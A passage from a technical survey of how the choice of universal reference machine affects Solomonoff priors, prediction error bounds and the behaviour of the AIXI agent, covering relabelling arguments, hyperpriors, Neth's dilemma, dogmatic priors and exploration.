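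Müller's result is narrower, though his relabelling proof extends beyond random walks. Any method that gives U and σ∘U the same probability for every relabelling σ must give every universal machine probability zero. This includes every method that depends only on how machines emulate one another, since relabelling preserves those relations. A successful criterion must therefore use something besides emulation.

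Such criteria are easy to find. One is to choose the universal Turing machine with the fewest states and symbols, with some rule for breaking ties. Relabelling the outputs usually makes a Turing machine larger, so this criterion distinguishes U from σ∘U. Müller would presumably reply that counting states is as arbitrary as choosing a machine. That may be true, but his theorems do not prove it.

The gas example is also weaker than it looks, because a short program can convert a list with positions first into one with velocities first, so the two encodings give nearly the same complexity on any ordinary machine. Large disagreements require a very complicated σ, such as one that exchanges a random million-bit string with a string of a million zeros. Excluding such a σ on the grounds that nobody would use it leads back to Hutter's regress, since "complicated" here means complicated on an ordinary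 machine.

### Physical criteria

Physics is an obvious place to look for something that relabelling does not preserve, because real machines take up space and use time and energy. Dewey (2014), in *Additively efficient universal computers*, considers running costs. Simulating another machine usually slows its programs down by a factor, which is why the invariance theorem fails for time-limited complexity. Dewey calls a computer u *additively efficient* if, for every other computer i in some collection, there are a program p and a constant c such that u gives the same result on px as i does on x, and

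cost(u, px) ≤ cost(i, x) + c, for every input x on which i halts

The physicist David Deutsch argued that such computers could exist. A machine that can build other machines can build a copy of i and give it the input, instead of simulating i step by step. The copy then runs at its own speed. The constant c is the overhead of building the copy.

Dewey turns this into a theorem with two conditions. A computation must use no more resources than the sum of what its parts use, and some constructor must be able to build any computer in the collection using an amount of resources that does not depend on the input. Time and memory plausibly meet both conditions. Space multiplied by time does not, because a long input occupies memory while the constructor builds the machine that will run on it.

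As an example, Dewey adds 21 states and one symbol to a small universal Turing machine designed by Marvin Minsky. On the enlarged machine, the five-symbol program `y1yA0` can write any other program on the tape and start it. For the physical world, there are only plausibility arguments. Dewey weakens the requirement there to a machine that could build anything humanity could ever build, which no present-day computer is flexible enough to do.

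If U is additively efficient, time-limited complexity satisfies a much better inequality than the one for ordinary Turing machines:

K_U^(t+a)(x) ≤ K_V^t(x) + c

where a is a fixed number of extra steps instead of a factor that grows with t. This is a real gain, but it does not help to choose between machines that differ in which programs are short. Give an additively efficient machine U_bad's one-bit program for s, and all its other programs take only a little longer to start, so it is still additively efficient. Dewey's criterion excludes slow machines and leaves the length of compilers alone.

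Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes that the universe itself should be the reference machine. The complexity of a message x is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can emit it:

C_V(x) = min { volume(M) : M emits x }

Each machine gets a prior weight proportional to e^(−λ × volume), where λ is a constant. Özkural argues that this weighting removes the theory's arbitrary constants, since two machines can be compared without any "glue code". He also means it to answer the philosopher Panu Raatikainen, who constructed strange reference machines by reshuffling the numbering of programs. A machine would have to store any such reshuffling, so a large one would give it a large volume.

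This breaks the symmetry between U and σ∘U, at least for rearrangements that happen inside the machine. But someone still has to decide what counts as emitting x. Özkural imagines a device that emits photons, with each frequency standing for a letter. The table of frequencies and letters belongs to the observer and adds nothing to the volume of the device, so a complicated table could make a complex message look simple, which is a physical version of Müller's renaming problem.

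Özkural offers six alternatives to volume, based on energy or on action (energy multiplied by time), but gives no reason to prefer any one of them. The prior also depends on λ. Özkural calls 1 the unbiased value but adds that a smaller one may be preferable. A difference of 100 units of volume changes the prior by a factor of about 2.7 × 10^43 if λ is 1, and by about 22,000 if λ is 0.1.

Özkural admits that the universe is the lowest-level computer and that science does not yet have a complete description of it. Solving problems on a human scale would be infeasible without prior knowledge, which would have to be added in a separate memory bank. According to Özkural, Solomonoff himself had found an objective universal device but dismissed it because it contained no prior information.

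### Averaging over machines

If no machine is special, one might use all of them and take a weighted average of their priors. Müller wanted the weights to follow from the machines themselves. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, allows any weights that are positive for every universal machine, add up to at most 1 and can be approximated from below by a program. Young calls such a set of weights a *hyperprior*, H. The averaged prior is

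P_H(x) = Σ H(U) × M_U(x), summed over the universal machines U

Young proves that the priors obtained by averaging under a hyperprior are exactly the universal priors of single machines. For every hyperprior, some universal machine has P_H as its own prior.

The converse may be more surprising. Take the prior of any universal machine, even U_bad, and call it ξ. Let c be any average over all the machines. Since ξ is itself a mixture of all computable hypotheses, and of everything else that a program can approximate from below, it already contains c with some positive weight. Choose δ smaller than that weight, remove δ × c from ξ, and rescale what is left to get ξ′. Then

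ξ = (1 − δ) × ξ′ + δ × c

and ξ′ is still a universal prior. So ξ is an average over all machines in which the machine with prior ξ′ gets nearly all the weight.

An average over machines can thus be as biased as any single machine. Preventing this would require restricting the hyperprior, and choosing a restriction raises the same problem as choosing a machine. Young acknowledges that the method depends on its hyperprior just as ordinary universal induction depends on its machine. Young also regards the theorem as a partial answer to the problem of identifying natural Turing machines, which Hutter posed in 2009. If some machines are better for induction than others, a definition of the better class cannot allow arbitrary weights over all universal machines.

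No algorithm can decide in general whether a machine is universal, so nobody can list exactly the universal machines. The theorem does resolve this technical problem, since Young shows that including other machines in the average does not change the class of priors, provided that every universal machine is included.

Hyperpriors are useful for learning from a collection of separate sequences. Each sequence shifts weight towards the machines that predicted it well. If the process that generates the sequences has weight 2^(−1000) in the hyperprior, the total excess error is less than 1,000 bits, however many sequences there are. For a million sequences, that is an average of less than a thousandth of a bit per sequence. The data therefore help determine which machines get the most weight, but the initial weights still come from the hyperprior.

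### Fixing one machine

Researchers could also agree to publish all complexities relative to one machine, perhaps one of Tromp's or Chaitin's. Their results would be comparable, and nobody could adapt the machine to the data afterwards. This protection is useful even if the machine is odd, because very few random strings have short programs on any machine chosen in advance. But the agreement would give no reason to think that hypotheses with short programs on that machine are more likely to be true.

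*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) also fixes a single reference machine U, but gives it a second input, called an *oracle*. The oracle q contains all the information the observer already has, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. M^q(x) is the probability that U prints something beginning with x when its program is random and it can look things up in q. The paper argues that the choice of U is not a strong commitment, because if a better programming language exists, its interpreter is in q, and a program only has to give the interpreter's address.

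They prove a bound on how much better another predictor can do. Let p be the code of a rival predictor and μ_p(x) the probability it gives to the data x. Then

log₂ (μ_p(x) / M^q(x)) ≤ log₂ (M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)) + a constant that depends only on U

where M^(p,q) has access to both p and q. The right-hand side measures how much p reveals about the data beyond what q already contains. A rival can do much better only if its code includes such information, as it would if somebody had written next year's stock prices into it. A long program full of random bits that have nothing to do with x gains no advantage, although a bound based on the length of p would have allowed it one.

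The constant remains. Ebtekar and colleagues say that one can choose U to make all the constants in their paper small, but that choice is again a judgement about which machines are reasonable. More importantly, much of the choice of machine has become a choice of oracle. Even the order of the oracle's contents matters, because a distant address takes more bits to write. In the paper's code for numbers, one billion takes 59 bits. If U_bad's million random bits are at the start of q, a short program can print them.

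Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the reference machine and give up on an absolute measure of it, because they aim to favour hypotheses that are accessible to a particular observer. They illustrate the role of arrangement with Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. Directions to a given book would be as complex as its text, so the library is useless as a source of information. If somebody had put *Hamlet* on an altar, however, short directions would be enough to find it.

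## How predictions change with the reference machine

The choice of reference machine might not matter much for prediction, even if no machine is the natural one. Solomonoff showed in 1978 that a universal prior's total prediction error is finite on any computable source of data, whichever machine defines the prior. The choice of machine affects how large that total can be.

### The error bound

Write the universal prior as a weighted average of hypotheses:

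ξ_U(x) = Σ w(ν) × ν(x), summed over every computable hypothesis ν

Here ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to data beginning with x. The weights w(ν) are 2^(−K_U(ν)), scaled up so that they add up to 1. Suppose that a computable source μ generates the data. Since μ is one of the hypotheses and no term in the sum is negative,

ξ_U(x) ≥ 2^(−K_U(μ)) × μ(x)

This property is called *dominance*. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

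log₂ (μ(x) / ξ_U(x)) ≤ K_U(μ)

Both μ(x) and ξ_U(x) are products of successive predictions, one for each bit of x, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per prediction. On average over data from μ, each term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two predictions, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The last ingredient is an inequality that Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, take from a textbook: the squared error of a prediction is at most ln 2 times this divergence. Adding up all the predictions gives

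total expected squared error ≤ ln 2 × K_U(μ) ≈ 0.69 × K_U(μ)

The squared error of one prediction is the squared difference between the prior's and the source's probability of a 0, plus the same for a 1. The bound on the total expected error does not depend on the number of predictions, so the expected errors must shrink towards zero as the data grow.

Suppose that μ has a complexity of 100 bits on U, and that the compiler constant between U and another machine V is 200 bits. The complexity of μ on V can then be as high as 300 bits. The limit on total error is 69 for the prior based on U and up to 208 for the one based on V, an increase of up to 139. Over a million predictions, this increase averages a negligible 0.00014 per prediction at most.

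A limit of 208 on the total squared error rules out nothing about the first hundred predictions, because each can have a squared error of at most 2, for a total of at most 200. The bound also doesn't determine when the errors will stop, because it limits only their sum.

If the source μ is deterministic, such as one that produces only zeros, dominance guarantees that the prior gives the actual data a probability of at least 2^(−K_U(μ)), however long the data are. Each time the prior makes a mistake, by giving the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the data falls by at least half. This can happen at most K_U(μ) times, so a 200-bit compiler constant allows up to 200 additional mistakes.

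*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a version of this result that assumes nothing about where the data come from. It uses *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability a predictor gave to the bit that came next. On every sequence, the total log loss of a weighted average of predictors exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most −log₂ of that predictor's weight. Universal priors therefore do nearly as well as any computable predictor in the long run, even if nature is not computable.

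### Why universal priors come to agree

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem in 1962 that compares two priors. Let p and q be probability distributions over infinite sequences, and suppose that every event with positive probability under p also has positive probability under q. If an observer updates both on the first n bits of a sequence, then with p-probability 1 the largest difference, over all events, between the two updated probabilities goes to zero as n grows. This covers events in the distant future as well as the next bit.

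Universal priors meet the condition because ξ_U and ξ_V are weighted averages of the same hypotheses, with a positive weight on each. If an event has positive probability under ξ_U, then some hypothesis gives it positive probability, and so ξ_V does too. Their predictions therefore almost surely come to agree. By the same argument, the predictions of both almost surely come to agree with those of any computable source that generates the data.

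The theorem applies to proper probability distributions, but the coin-tossing prior M_U is not quite one. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M_U(x0) and M_U(x1) can add up to less than M_U(x). *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) assumes that such priors have been rescaled to remove this gap before they are compared. The average ξ_U avoids the problem because all its hypotheses are proper distributions.

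Almost-sure convergence also allows exceptions. According to Sterkenburg, for every pair of universal priors of the M_U type there are infinite sequences on which their predictions never converge. Convergence also requires both priors to be conditioned on the same data, which an agent that avoids certain actions may never collect. The two machines must be chosen before the data arrive, since a machine chosen afterwards can have any string built in.

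### Green, grue and the short run

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined an emerald as *grue* if it is green and has already been observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses lead to different predictions about the next one. A universal prior might favour green because it is simpler. If 0 stands for green and 1 for blue, "all green" is an endless string of zeros, while "all grue" is a string of zeros followed by ones. In Python, the first needs a two-line loop and the second also needs a counter.

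Neth argues that how simple a sequence is depends on which operations the language treats as basic. On a suitably "gruesome" universal machine, a sequence of zeros followed by ones is simpler than a sequence of zeros alone. Goodman had made the same point against calling "green" a simpler word than "grue".

It is easy to build such a machine V from an ordinary machine U:

- if the program begins with k ones and then a 0, for any k from 0 to 199, print 10 + k zeros and then ones forever;
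- if the program begins with 200 ones, do whatever U does with the rest.

Suppose an observer who uses V has seen 10 + k emeralds, all green. The program that is about to switch to blue has weight 2^(−(k+1)). All the other programs that still fit the data begin with k + 1 ones, so their total weight is no greater. V therefore assigns probability at least 1/2 to the next emerald being blue. It does this 200 times in a row, from the 11th emerald to the 210th, and after that it makes the same predictions as U.

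The prefix that lets V run U's programs is 200 bits long, so the error bound allows 200 additional mistakes. V's predictions merge with U's, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, but a designer can delay this for as long as they like by replacing 200 with a larger number. V is also much less extreme than a machine with a million random bits built in. The prefix that lets U run V's programs only has to describe the two rules above, so it is probably short, and V would pass Hutter's test for natural machines at any realistic limit on compiler length.

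Long-run agreement therefore does not determine what to expect of the next emerald. Neth concedes, for the sake of argument, that this agreement gives universal priors some kind of objectivity, and then asks whether anybody can make use of it.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics of universal priors commonly object that the priors depend on the choice of machine and cannot be computed. Defenders reply that the priors converge despite this dependence, and that computable methods can approximate them. Neth argues that these replies don't work together, because computable approximations to universal priors need not converge to one another.

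The proof uses an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Let p be any computable probability distribution over infinite sequences of bits. We can build a sequence D one bit at a time, always choosing a bit to which p gives a probability of 1/2 or less. D is computable because p is. But p gives the first n bits of D a probability of at most 2^(−n), so it gives D a probability of zero. Every computable prior therefore rules out some computable sequence in advance. The argument fails for a universal prior only because that prior is uncomputable, so no program can construct D from it.

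Two computable priors can exclude different sequences, and then the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins no longer guarantees that they merge. Let q treat every bit as the toss of a fair coin. Let p give a weight of 1/2 to the same hypothesis and 1/2 to the sequence of all zeros, to which q gives a probability of zero. After ten zeros, p gives a probability of 99.9% that no 1 will ever appear. As more zeros arrive, this probability approaches 1 while q's stays at zero, so the same evidence moves the two priors towards complete disagreement. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that, for any priors p and q, if p gives positive probability to some event that q excludes, then p also gives positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement.

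Two approximations can differ because they use different machines or different methods of approximation. Even someone who found the one natural machine would therefore still have to choose a method, and more data might not correct for that choice.

An anonymous referee suggested replying to Neth that the approximations are only tools for calculating an agent's real prior, so it doesn't matter whether they converge. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem if an agent could have an uncomputable prior. However, it seems plausible that any physical agent can represent and act on only a computable one.

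Sterkenburg gives a further reason for doubt. A prediction is a ratio of two probabilities, and the estimates of both rise with more computing time. The estimate of their ratio can therefore move in either direction, so a longer calculation may give a worse prediction. The forecaster has to stop at some point and use the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the forecaster is using a computable predictor, which has its own sequence D.

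The other main reply is to accept only approximations that exclude the same events. Suppose two researchers each average over all hypotheses that a program can calculate in polynomial time, which means in at most some fixed power of the length of the data. One weights the hypotheses by program length on U and the other by program length on V. Ordinary machines can simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown, so both averages contain the same hypotheses. The averages are computable, though very slow to compute, and their predictions merge whichever two ordinary machines the researchers use.

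Neth objects to replies of this kind because the shared approximations exclude some computable sequences from the start, while a universal prior was meant to assume nothing beyond computability. The objection is correct, but the assumption in this example is mild, and many scientists would probably accept it. They would then be in the same position as other Bayesians, who can expect to agree in the long run only if they already share some assumptions about the world. Neth thinks this should not trouble subjective Bayesians, who never claimed that their priors were universal.

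### Weights and Occam's razor

Sterkenburg explains that varying the universal machine U in the coin-tossing prior M_U gives exactly the same set of priors as varying the weights in a weighted average of hypotheses, provided that the weights are computable and positive. The averages here are over a slightly larger class of hypotheses, those that a program can approximate from below. Choosing a machine therefore amounts to choosing weights for the hypotheses, as any Bayesian does, and someone who wants to give "grue" a weight of 1/2 can find a machine that does so.

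A result by Sterkenburg weakens the claim that universal priors justify Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The usual argument assumes that fair coin tosses produce the programs, but a biased coin, or almost any other computable source of random bits, generates the same set of priors as the machine varies. If the coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of a hundred ones has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, while a program of ten zeros has a probability of 1 in 10 billion. One can therefore describe the same prior as favouring short programs on one machine or programs with many ones on another.

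Sterkenburg's main objection is that the proofs do not use the preference for simplicity. The error bound and the merging of priors both rely on dominance, which requires every hypothesis to have a positive weight, whether or not that weight reflects simplicity. With arbitrary weights, the limit on total error is ln 2 × log₂(1/w(μ)), which becomes ln 2 × K_U(μ) only when program lengths set the weights. Any set of weights also defines a notion of simplicity by which it favours simple hypotheses, because one can treat log₂(1/w(ν)) as the length of a description of ν. For example, a forecaster who gives a hypothesis a weight of 1/1,024 is in effect using a language that describes it in ten bits.

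Part of Occam's razor still holds. The weights can't add up to more than 1, so no more than a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of at least 1/1,000. The coding theorem also implies that computable weights can't exceed 2^(−K_U(ν)) by more than a constant factor, so no computable choice of weights can favour complicated hypotheses in general, though it can favour any particular ones. This is much weaker than the claim that the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is probably the best.

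Sterkenburg is also sceptical of the advice, which goes back to Solomonoff, to treat the universal prior as a "gold standard" that practical methods should approximate. For any computable prediction method, someone can design a universal machine that runs only this method within a given limit on program length and running time. The method then counts as an approximation to that machine's prior. The advice therefore rules out no computable method until someone specifies the machine. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to examine which assumptions a method makes and when they are appropriate.

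### Learned predictors tested on another machine

In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed approximating a universal prior by training a neural network on the output of random programs. In the ideal case, each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random according to the weights w, and the network learns to minimise its average log loss. ξ_U is the predictor that minimises this loss exactly. Li and Teng studied the case where training falls slightly short, so that the network's total log loss on the training distribution exceeds that of ξ_U by up to η bits on average.

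The average effect is small. If the test sources come from the same distribution as the training sources, the shortfall adds at most 0.69 × η to the total squared error. For an individual source μ, however, the limit on total error becomes about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w(μ)) + η / w(μ))

If w(μ) is 2^(−30) and η is a thousandth of a bit, the second term is more than a million, while the limit for ξ_U is about 21.

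Li and Teng prove that a penalty of this size can occur. Suppose that ξ_U gives some opening string a probability q, and that μ always produces this string. Change ξ_U so that it predicts 50:50 for the next η/q steps after the string, as long as the data continue to match μ. Because training data rarely begin with the string, this change adds at most η in total to the average log loss. On data from μ, however, all of those predictions are errors. For infinitely many sources, q is small enough that the total error grows in proportion to η × 2^(K_U(μ)).

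Changing the reference machine turns rare sources into common ones. Suppose that the network trains on sources weighted by U and someone tests it on sources weighted by V. If the complexities on the two machines differ by at most c, the weights differ by a factor of at most 4^c, or 2^c for the complexities and another 2^c for the scaling that makes the weights add up to 1. Compared with the ideal predictor for V's weights, the network's additional error is then at most

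ln 2 × (√(2c) + √(4^c × η))²

For c = 10 and η = 0.000001, this is about 21. For c = 200, η would have to be around 10^(−120) to have as small an effect, which no training procedure could achieve. Even if η were zero, the limit would be 277, because the network would still have the wrong prior.

These are upper limits, and the error for two ordinary machines may well be smaller. In the worst case, however, the error does grow exponentially in c. If a machine has a one-bit program for one of Li and Teng's difficult sources and otherwise works like U, at least half of the test weight falls on that source, so the average error grows roughly in proportion to 2^c × η.

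Li and Teng suggest giving an important group of sources a fixed share of the training data. With two machines, half of the training sequences could come from sources weighted by U and half from sources weighted by V. Each source's weight under either machine is then at most twice its training weight. If η is a thousandth of a bit, the additional error is at most 0.76 for a test on either machine, however large c is. But this only protects against machines included in the training mix.

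Putnam's argument applies to learned predictors too. If η were finite over an unlimited number of predictions, Li and Teng's limit would be finite for every computable source. The network would then eventually predict every computable sequence correctly, which no computable predictor can do. So for an actual network, η can be finite only up to some fixed length of data. The results on average error and on changes of machine hold for any such length but may fail beyond it.

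### Predictions that hold for every machine

Another option is to leave the machine unspecified and accept only predictions that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) describes a theory that does this, *algorithmic idealism*, which Müller defends and McQueen disputes. In this theory, observers are patterns of information, and a universal prior gives the probability of each observer's possible next experiences.

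As a run of 1s grows, the predicted probability that the next symbol is also a 1 approaches certainty. This holds only if the reference machine stays fixed as the data grow. Otherwise, someone could switch machines after each 1, always picking one that predicts a 0 next.

The policy removes the arbitrary choice but also rules out most forecasts. It excludes "After a thousand ones, the next bit is a 1 with probability of at least 99%", because this is false on a machine like V with a larger number built in. The length of run needed to reach 99% is finite but depends on the machine, and no length is enough for all machines. McQueen and Müller acknowledge that the theory does not quite give concrete numbers. They compare its use to perturbation theory in physics, where results hold when some quantity is "small" and physicists manage without defining the word exactly.

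The theory's most interesting predictions are about particular observers, and these predictions can change with the choice of machine. One concerns *Boltzmann brains*, which form by chance out of random fluctuations, complete with false memories. Müller argues that an observer with ordinary memories should expect ordinary experiences to continue, however many Boltzmann brains the universe contains. An observer's memories are a very long but finite string, and for any finite string some universal machine makes a bizarre continuation the most likely. The prediction therefore holds only for machines whose compiler constants are small compared with the amount of data, and that condition leads to the same regress as Hutter's test.

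## How an agent's actions change with the reference machine

A forecaster receives the same data whatever it predicts, so the data can correct any universal prior in the long run. But an agent's actions partly determine the data it gets. If its prior makes some action look bad, the agent may never try that action and so never collect the evidence that would correct the prior.

### AIXI

AIXI extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. The agent and its environment take turns. At step t the agent outputs an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. A *policy* π is a rule that picks each action from the history so far. An environment ν gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected average reward, in which the reward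 at step t has weight γ_t:

V_ν(π) = expected value of (γ_1 r_1 + γ_2 r_2 + …) / (γ_1 + γ_2 + …)

The reward weights have a finite sum, so rewards far in the future count for little. If all the weights after step m are zero, the agent has a lifetime of m steps.

AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it averages over all of them:

ξ(e_1…e_t | a_1…a_t) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e_1…e_t | a_1…a_t)

The averaged environment ξ is a sum over every environment ν whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with weights w(ν) = 2^(−K_U(ν)). AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. Hutter's introduction to the theory, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, mentions strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he wrote that "any reasonable U" would do as the reference machine.

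Some guarantees for prediction carry over to agents. As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value almost surely converges to the true value. But this theorem covers only the policy that AIXI follows.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can pull one of two levers, and that the left one always pays 0.6. The agent's prior gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that the right lever always pays 1, and 0.8 to the hypothesis that pulling it breaks the device, after which neither lever pays again. Pulling the right lever therefore has an expected payoff of 0.2 per pull, so the agent pulls the left one forever. All its predictions come true, and the two probabilities never change. Now suppose that on another reference machine the program for the first hypothesis is two bits shorter and the program for the second is two bits longer. The probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and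 the agent pulls the right lever immediately, even though a difference of two bits would hardly matter to a forecaster.

*Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) proved that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal and extended the result to any static prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructed universal priors that make AIXI behave very badly.

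### The indifference prior

The *indifference prior* applies to an agent that lives for m steps and has two possible actions, 0 and 1. It uses a machine U′ built from an ordinary machine U. The first m bits of every program for U′ are a mask. U′ runs the rest of the program on U, but flips the agent's action at each step where the mask has a 1. If the agent's actions are 101 and the mask is 011, the program on U receives 110.

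The bits of a random program are fair coin tosses, so all 2^m masks are equally likely. Whatever the agent does, each possible sequence of actions is equally likely to reach the program on U. A one-time pad hides a message in the same way. The agent may work out earlier bits of the mask from what it has seen, but they carry no information about the next bit. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

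U′ is universal, because it can run any program for U that is preceded by a mask of m zeros. The mask is m bits long, so for an agent with a lifetime of a million steps, the machine must have no program shorter than a million bits. Leike and Hutter note that prediction has a similar weakness in the short run, and that the construction fails if the lifetime increases while the machine stays the same. The indifference prior is thus an extreme case in which the compiler constant exceeds the amount of data.

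### The dogmatic prior

The *dogmatic prior* is more worrying because it needs only a small constant. Choose any computable policy π, however foolish, and define an environment ν_π with two rules:

- as long as every action so far agrees with π, produce percepts with the same probabilities as ξ;
- from the first action that departs from π, give a blank observation and a reward of 0 forever.

Leike and Hutter call the second condition "hell". They mix this environment with the ordinary average ξ:

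ξ′ = ½ × ν_π + (ε/2) × ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Every environment has a positive weight in ξ, so it also has one in ξ′. That makes ξ′ a universal prior too, and some universal machine produces it.

If ε = 0.01, the initial weights are 0.5 for ν_π and 0.005 for ξ, a ratio of 100 to 1. While the agent follows π, ν_π and ξ give the same probability to every percept, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor. The ratio therefore remains 100 to 1 after any amount of experience. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.9901 and 0.0099.

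Consider the agent's next choice after a history h in which it has always followed π. Let V be the value that ξ assigns to continuing with π. On this policy ν_π and ξ agree about rewards too, so

value of continuing = 0.9901 × V + 0.0099 × V = V

After a departure, ν_π gives no reward and ξ gives at most 1, so

value of departing ≤ 0.9901 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099

The agent therefore follows π whenever V is greater than 0.01. If π earns 0.02 at every step and some other action would earn 1 at every step, the agent will still follow π. It continues to learn as usual within ξ, so it ends up with an accurate estimate of the reward from π. Its only false belief is about what would happen if it did something else.

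One experiment would be enough to refute that belief. After a departure, ν_π assigns probability zero to every percept except a blank observation with no reward, so any other percept would reduce the weight of ν_π to zero. The agent might try such a departure if V fell below 0.0099, since it would then have little to lose. In an online discussion of the result, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a participant imagined an AIXI that only outputs "I am stupid". A trainer could in principle punish it by withholding all reward, but if ε is small enough, the occasional accidental reward might keep it repeating the phrase.

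In Leike and Hutter's construction, the prefix that lets the dogmatic machine run U's programs needs log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The prefix that lets U run the dogmatic machine's programs has to describe U, π and ε, so it is short if π is a simple policy such as "always do nothing". Seven more bits raise the limit on a forecaster's total squared error by less than 5, but they can make an agent lose nearly all the reward it could have had, for as long as it runs. For a given pair of machines, Li and Teng's limit for learned predictors does not depend on the source or the number of predictions. Leike and Hutter's construction shows that no theorem of this kind can hold for AIXI.

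The agent can fail even at simple tasks. Suppose that it earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and that π gets only every third bit right. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π will be right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this failure. Once it has learned that π's next answer will be wrong, it expects no reward from following π at that step, so the prospect of hell gives it no reason to do so.

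Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a second version of the proof, which pairs each environment with a copy that punishes departures from π. The copies share a weight of 1 − ε and the originals share ε. This proof works even when the averaged environment is not one of the hypotheses, so the problem is not limited to AIXI's enormous set of environments.

### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

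In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring the intelligence of a policy by its average value over all computable environments:

Υ_ξ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V_ν(π) = V_ξ(π)

AIXI gets the highest possible score when the test uses the same reference machine as the agent, but it can get almost the lowest when the machines differ. An agent that minimises reward gets the lowest score, and a computable policy can come arbitrarily close to that score by storing this agent's first k actions in a table, where k is large enough for later rewards to be negligible. There are only finitely many histories of k steps, and the expected future reward after each is positive, so some positive ε is smaller than all of these expected rewards. With that ε, the dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow the table for all k steps. The resulting agent is optimal under its own prior but scores close to the minimum on the original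 test.

The test is even easier to rig. Let a be the first action that some AIXI takes. Define an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the first action is a, and 1 forever otherwise. Assign this environment a weight of 0.99 and the ordinary average a weight of 0.01. That AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. For any two policies with different first actions, one such test therefore ranks the first near the top and the second near the bottom, and another reverses them. Doing nothing can also come as close as desired to the highest score under a suitable universal prior.

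Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal* on every machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so the definition does not depend on weights. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose another policy does better than π in some environment. Then there is a history h, possible under both policies, after which they choose different actions. One can construct an environment that reproduces h and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever if it does not. The other policy does worse than π there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to contain h and one action. Leike extended the proof to policies that choose at random.

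Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, but its proponents still use it as a standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under the universal prior. This is true by definition for every reference machine, including the dogmatic ones. The paper also calls the universal prior "not an arbitrary choice" because it follows from first principles of algorithmic information theory. Those principles may justify giving every environment a positive weight, but they do not determine the ratio between ξ and ν_π.

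### Exploration and optimism

A natural remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. The usual standard is *asymptotic optimality*, which requires the value of the agent's policy to approach the best achievable value in the true environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that no agent meets a strong version of this standard in all computable environments. For some ways of discounting future rewards, some agents meet a weaker version, which requires only that the average shortfall over time vanish. Lattimore's later design BayesExp, which adds periods of exploration to a Bayesian agent, meets the weaker version with any reference machine.

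Leike studied *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one *effective horizon*, and then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which the remaining rewards hardly count. Leike proved that this agent's expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment in its class. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred comes from the ordinary environments. The best policy for such an environment will often depart from π, and the agent will then learn from a single percept that there is no hell. AIXI has the same beliefs but always acts on their average, so it never departs from π to find this out.

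But some environments do contain hells, traps where nothing the agent does matters. Once an agent has fallen into one, every policy is optimal, so the agent counts as asymptotically optimal from then on. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions even when it assigns a high probability to their being extremely harmful. In an example from the online discussion, two theories of physics fit all the data so far, and an experiment that could decide between them would destroy the universe if one of them is true. Whether to run it depends on how probable that theory is, so a rate of exploration that ignores the prior cannot be right both when that probability is high and when it is low.

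The remedy works much better where the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike proved that in such environments, under mild conditions on discounting, Thompson sampling's total reward falls behind the best policy's by an amount that grows more slowly than time. A plain Bayesian agent can also do well in some of these cases. In an *ergodic* Markov decision process, the agent can get from any state to any other, so no hell is possible. If all the agent's hypotheses are of this kind and its effective horizon grows without limit, its value converges to the best achievable value whatever its prior. Many games and laboratory tasks allow a fresh start, but it is hard to defend the assumption that an agent acting in the wider world can always recover.

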